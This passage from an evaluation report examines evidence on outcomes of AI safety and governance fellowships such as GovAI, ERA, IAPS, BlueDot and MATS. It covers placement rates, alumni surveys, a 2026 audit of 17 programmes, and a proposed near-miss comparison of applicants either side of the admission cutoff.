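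For his ERA project, he surveyed AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Because only 10% of the people he emailed replied, the sample may not represent the profession. The fellowship also helped him find respondents, since most of the safety researchers in the survey were ERA fellows.

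Field later joined MATS, a 12-week programme in Berkeley. In August and September 2025, he and two co-authors interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field also completed a master's degree in computer science, with a thesis on the inner workings of language models.

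As an IAPS fellow in 2026, Field used the interviews in an August post for one of IAPS's blogs, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026). He called on Congress to question AI companies under oath about automated research. He also proposed that the government run its own test of how long AI systems can work unaided and fund ways to verify international AI agreements.

Field's fellowship publications are surveys, interviews and recommendations. His technical background probably helped him question AI researchers, but none of this work required him to build a tool. He moved from the survey to the policy proposals over about two years and three fellowships. IAPS's page for applicants lists his publications but no later job.

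## What alumni records and surveys show about results

A programme's placement rate is the share of its alumni who work in the field at a stated time after the programme ends. Of the three fellowships, only GovAI currently publishes one. GovAI states in its annual report for 2025 that about 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in the field one year later. Most of the rest are in graduate study, temporary jobs or other fields.

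GovAI doesn't say how many alumni it counted, how it traced them or what makes a role longer-term. The report dates from early 2026, when none of the 81 fellows from 2025 had been out of the programme for a full year, so the figure must come from earlier and smaller cohorts. The 60% may also understate how well engineers do, because GovAI counts AI safety work among the "other fields" and so could exclude an engineer who left to test models. GovAI has now built its first full database of alumni careers, which could supply the missing details.

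BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. It does not say what counts as an impactful role, how many graduates it followed, or how it followed them. The figure covers all its courses, including one on biosecurity, so the rate for the governance course could be much higher or lower.

The 25% is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be at least 2,500 people, a large share of the few thousand who BlueDot says are working to make AI go well. The 25% probably describes a smaller group, such as recent graduates. Grants may also explain part of the result, since BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million to people who are changing careers or starting projects. A graduate who received a grant may have got the new role mainly because of it.

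ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 people, out of more than 200 fellows, who work on risks from advanced AI at places such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and GovAI, but it doesn't give the share of all fellows who do such work. ERA picked these 27 because they stayed in the field, so the list shows that such careers are possible but not how common they are. Parts of the list are out of date. For example, one person is listed under GovAI but now works at Microsoft, according to her profile on the same page.

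In 2023, when its fellowship covered existential risks in general, ERA guessed that roughly 80% of past fellows were still doing relevant work and 60% were doing direct research. It based the estimate on personal contact and "rough googling", and most of those alumni were still studying for degrees.

### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact's most detailed evidence concerns an older course on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, rather than its governance course. In 2022 it received 450 applications for the alignment course, offered 342 places and spent roughly £440 per student. It estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed the alumni, checked their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs, and counted 123 who worked in the field more or less full time. The share had risen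 from 5% to 36% (BlueDot gives 37%).

BlueDot then divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot credits the course with getting them there sooner and making them more effective. By that count, the course cost about £7,500 per career change (342 × £440 ÷ 20), which would be cheap.

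But the field grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and many people who wanted to join it in 2022 would have done so by 2024 anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". BlueDot could have run a better test by also looking up the 108 of 450 applicants to whom it made no offer, to see how many entered the field without the course. BlueDot also kept poor attendance records at the time, so the 342 applicants who received offers may include people who never attended.

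### Where 647 fellows went

Christopher Clay, an independent researcher, reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and past participants in nine fellowships. His sample includes only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. ERA reports 200 or more fellows, and Clay found 84 of them, which is consistent with his estimate.

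Alumni who don't list their fellowship on their profile are missing from the data, which could distort the results. People who have left AI have less reason to keep an AI fellowship on their profile, which would make retention look higher than it is. Some senior people still in the field may also remove theirs to avoid unwanted messages, which would make retention look lower.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
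|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The IAPS row is the least reliable. It covers only 12 people, and Clay elsewhere counts nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, more than the row's figures allow.

Clay provisionally found that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without formally defining AI safety work, and he regards it as only a rough indication. It doesn't contradict GovAI's 60%, which covers only longer-term governance jobs held a year after the fellowship. Clay included anything he judged to be AI safety work, however long ago the fellowship was.

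Some of the jobs are contentious. Clay estimated that around 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who described their work as advancing AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic teams that do pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. These people would count as successes in a placement rate that includes every job in AI, but some funders of the programmes might not see them that way.

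### Are second fellowships a waste?

More than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, which Clay thought inefficient. The true share is probably higher, because his data include people who were still in their first fellowship. ERA stands out because twice as many of its fellows did another fellowship afterwards as before. It seems to be an early step, often towards GovAI, and Clay found 13 direct moves between the two. Severin Field also moved on from ERA, first to MATS and then to IAPS.

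Several people who replied to Clay were less worried. One compared fellowships to the internships students do at different companies before graduating. Another pointed out that changing careers may take some people three months and others six, so a second fellowship may just be a longer transition. A third wondered whether some fellows return mainly for the money and would do better with a grant.

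The dataset gives some support to the relaxed view of repeat fellowships. Of the 139 people who did more than one fellowship, only 13 did one both before and after the fellowship Clay was tracking (80 + 72 − 139), so long chains of fellowships are rare. At ERA, where many fellows are students, a repeat rate of one in five looks like ordinary exploration. But repeat places go to people who have already had training, in a field where GovAI alone turns away more than 200 applications for every place. Clay has not reported whether people who took a second fellowship were more likely to end up in a job, which would be the most useful evidence on this question.

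### Results for engineers

No programme, survey or dataset reports results for engineers separately. Clay lists the effect of academic background as something his data could reveal, but he has not analysed it. The nearest substitute is the 2024 cohort at IAPS, which published a next step for all 12 fellows. Three had a background in engineering or computing:

- Romeo Dean, who was finishing a master's in computer science at Harvard, was due to join the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit.
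- Rida Fayyaz, an engineer by background who had managed technical projects at companies including Tesla and Apple, became a senior technical programme manager in responsible AI at Microsoft.
- Vinay Hiremath, a former software engineer, accepted a post at GovAI on international policy and standards.

All three found relevant work, but three people are too small a sample to estimate a placement rate. Fayyaz's experience might have been enough to get the Microsoft job without IAPS.

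The placement rate for the whole cohort depends heavily on how it is defined. Six of the 12, or 50%, had moved, or were about to move, into one main new job in the field. Counting everyone who expected to do at least some AI policy work raises the rate to 11 of 12, or 92%. The higher figure also includes a UN consultant and an adviser at the US cybersecurity agency, who both stayed in their existing jobs, and a graduate who combined several smaller posts.

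Three of the six new jobs were at The Future Society, a nonprofit where the fellows had done their projects. An engineer choosing a mentor at IAPS therefore has reason to consider the host organisation as a possible employer. IAPS's current programme page lists other employers of its alumni, including RAND and the Institute for Progress, but gives no numbers.

### The 2026 audit

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited the public evidence from 17 talent programmes. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page. The 17 programmes include BlueDot, ERA and MATS, but not GovAI or IAPS.

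| What the programme published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

The lack of comparison groups matters most, because without one nobody can estimate a programme's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme). GovAI and IAPS haven't published data on a comparison group for their fellowships either.

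The alumni survey from MATS, one of the more open programmes, shows why alumni's own accounts are weak evidence of a programme's effect. In it, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 46% of alumni answered, and the 78% combines "possibly" with the stronger answer "probably". Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. People that keen may well have entered the field anyway, in which case a high placement rate mostly reflects whom MATS selects rather than what it does for them.

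She also noticed that the richest programmes tended to publish the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, was not on the list, but after the audit appeared it released an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to funders. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

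### How MATS and funders answer

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the audit judged his programme by the wrong aim. MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. In the same alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Speed is a reasonable goal for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. Thomas-Walters answered that measuring it also requires a comparison. The time from application to first job would be easy to compare between fellows and rejected applicants.

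Kidd also said that funders know more than the public does. Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and published none of them, and he assumes that it has done the same for its other large grantees. Engineers choosing between programmes can't use these unpublished evaluations. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving writes that the organisation's surveys and conversations suggest "large and predictable effects" on people now working in AI safety. This evidence is relevant, but it has the same weakness as an alumni survey, because people who succeeded are describing what helped them and can't know what they would have done otherwise.

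Kidd's third point was that good evaluators are scarce. Judging whether a research career really reduces the risks from AI takes deep knowledge of the field, and grantmakers with that knowledge are hard to hire. He would welcome an independent evaluator modelled on the charity evaluator GiveWell, but said that MATS could not fund one without a conflict of interest. Critics with experience in global health answered that measuring a programme's effects is a separate skill. They are right about simpler outcomes, such as whether someone has a job in AI governance, which anyone can check with a search and a clear definition. An expert is needed only to judge the value of that person's work.

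### How a near-miss comparison would work

Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes compare applicants just above their admission cutoff with those just below it. Application scores are noisy, so two applicants a point apart are probably about equally promising. If one group later does much better, the programme is the likely cause.

Programmes could do this with past rounds by taking the old scores, choosing a definition of success, and looking up who was working in the field 18 months after the decision. Ideally, whoever looks this up would not know who had been admitted. Programmes would also need applicants' consent, or a documented legal basis, to use the scores this way.

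In an invented example, a fellowship admits 50 applicants just above its cutoff and rejects 50 just below it. After 18 months, 30 of the admitted group (60%) and 20 of the rejected group (40%) work in AI governance. The fellowship could advertise a 60% placement rate, but the comparison suggests that about 20 of those 30 people would have entered the field anyway, so the fellowship raised that rate by only 20 percentage points.

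Even that difference is uncertain, because a few people's luck could change it. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.19,

or about 19 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 1 point to 39. The margin depends heavily on the size of the groups:

| People in each group | Margin around a 20-point difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 points |
| 50 | 19 points |
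| 200 | 10 points |
| 500 | 6 points |

ERA's technical governance track takes about ten people per round, so one round would provide almost no evidence. GovAI had 81 fellows in 2025, but far fewer would have been close to its selection cutoff. Programmes would need to combine several years of data or pool their results. Pooling across programmes would give stronger evidence about fellowships in general, but it would hide which ones work best.

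Some rejected applicants join a different fellowship. Comparing fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected would therefore measure the advantage of one fellowship over another, and would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good raised a different objection: in a group of 15, the best three participants may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and those three are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the least difference to them. Neither has data on this. A near-miss comparison would be most useful for deciding whether to admit more people, which is an open question for IAPS as it expands.

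### Whether someone else would have filled the job

A fellowship can change a fellow's career without adding anything to the field. Suppose it helps an engineer get a job at an organisation that tests AI models. If the runner-up would have done the job just as well, the organisation is no better off, and the runner-up is still looking for work. The field gains only if the job would have stayed empty for longer or gone to a weaker candidate.

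Only employers can say which of these would have happened. Thomas-Walters suggests asking them, when they hire, who else was a finalist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. None of the 17 programmes has published such answers. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it was not otherwise considering.

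How much a programme adds by placing a graduate probably depends on the job. Junior safety researchers seem to be plentiful, so one more fellowship graduate often takes a place that a similar person would have filled. An experienced chip engineer who understands export law would be much harder to replace.

A fellowship may benefit employers even when it brings nobody new into the field. GovAI sorts through thousands of applications and then observes each fellow for three months, which saves later employers some of the work of finding and assessing candidates. Thomas-Walters accepts that this has value, and suggests estimating it by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person themselves.
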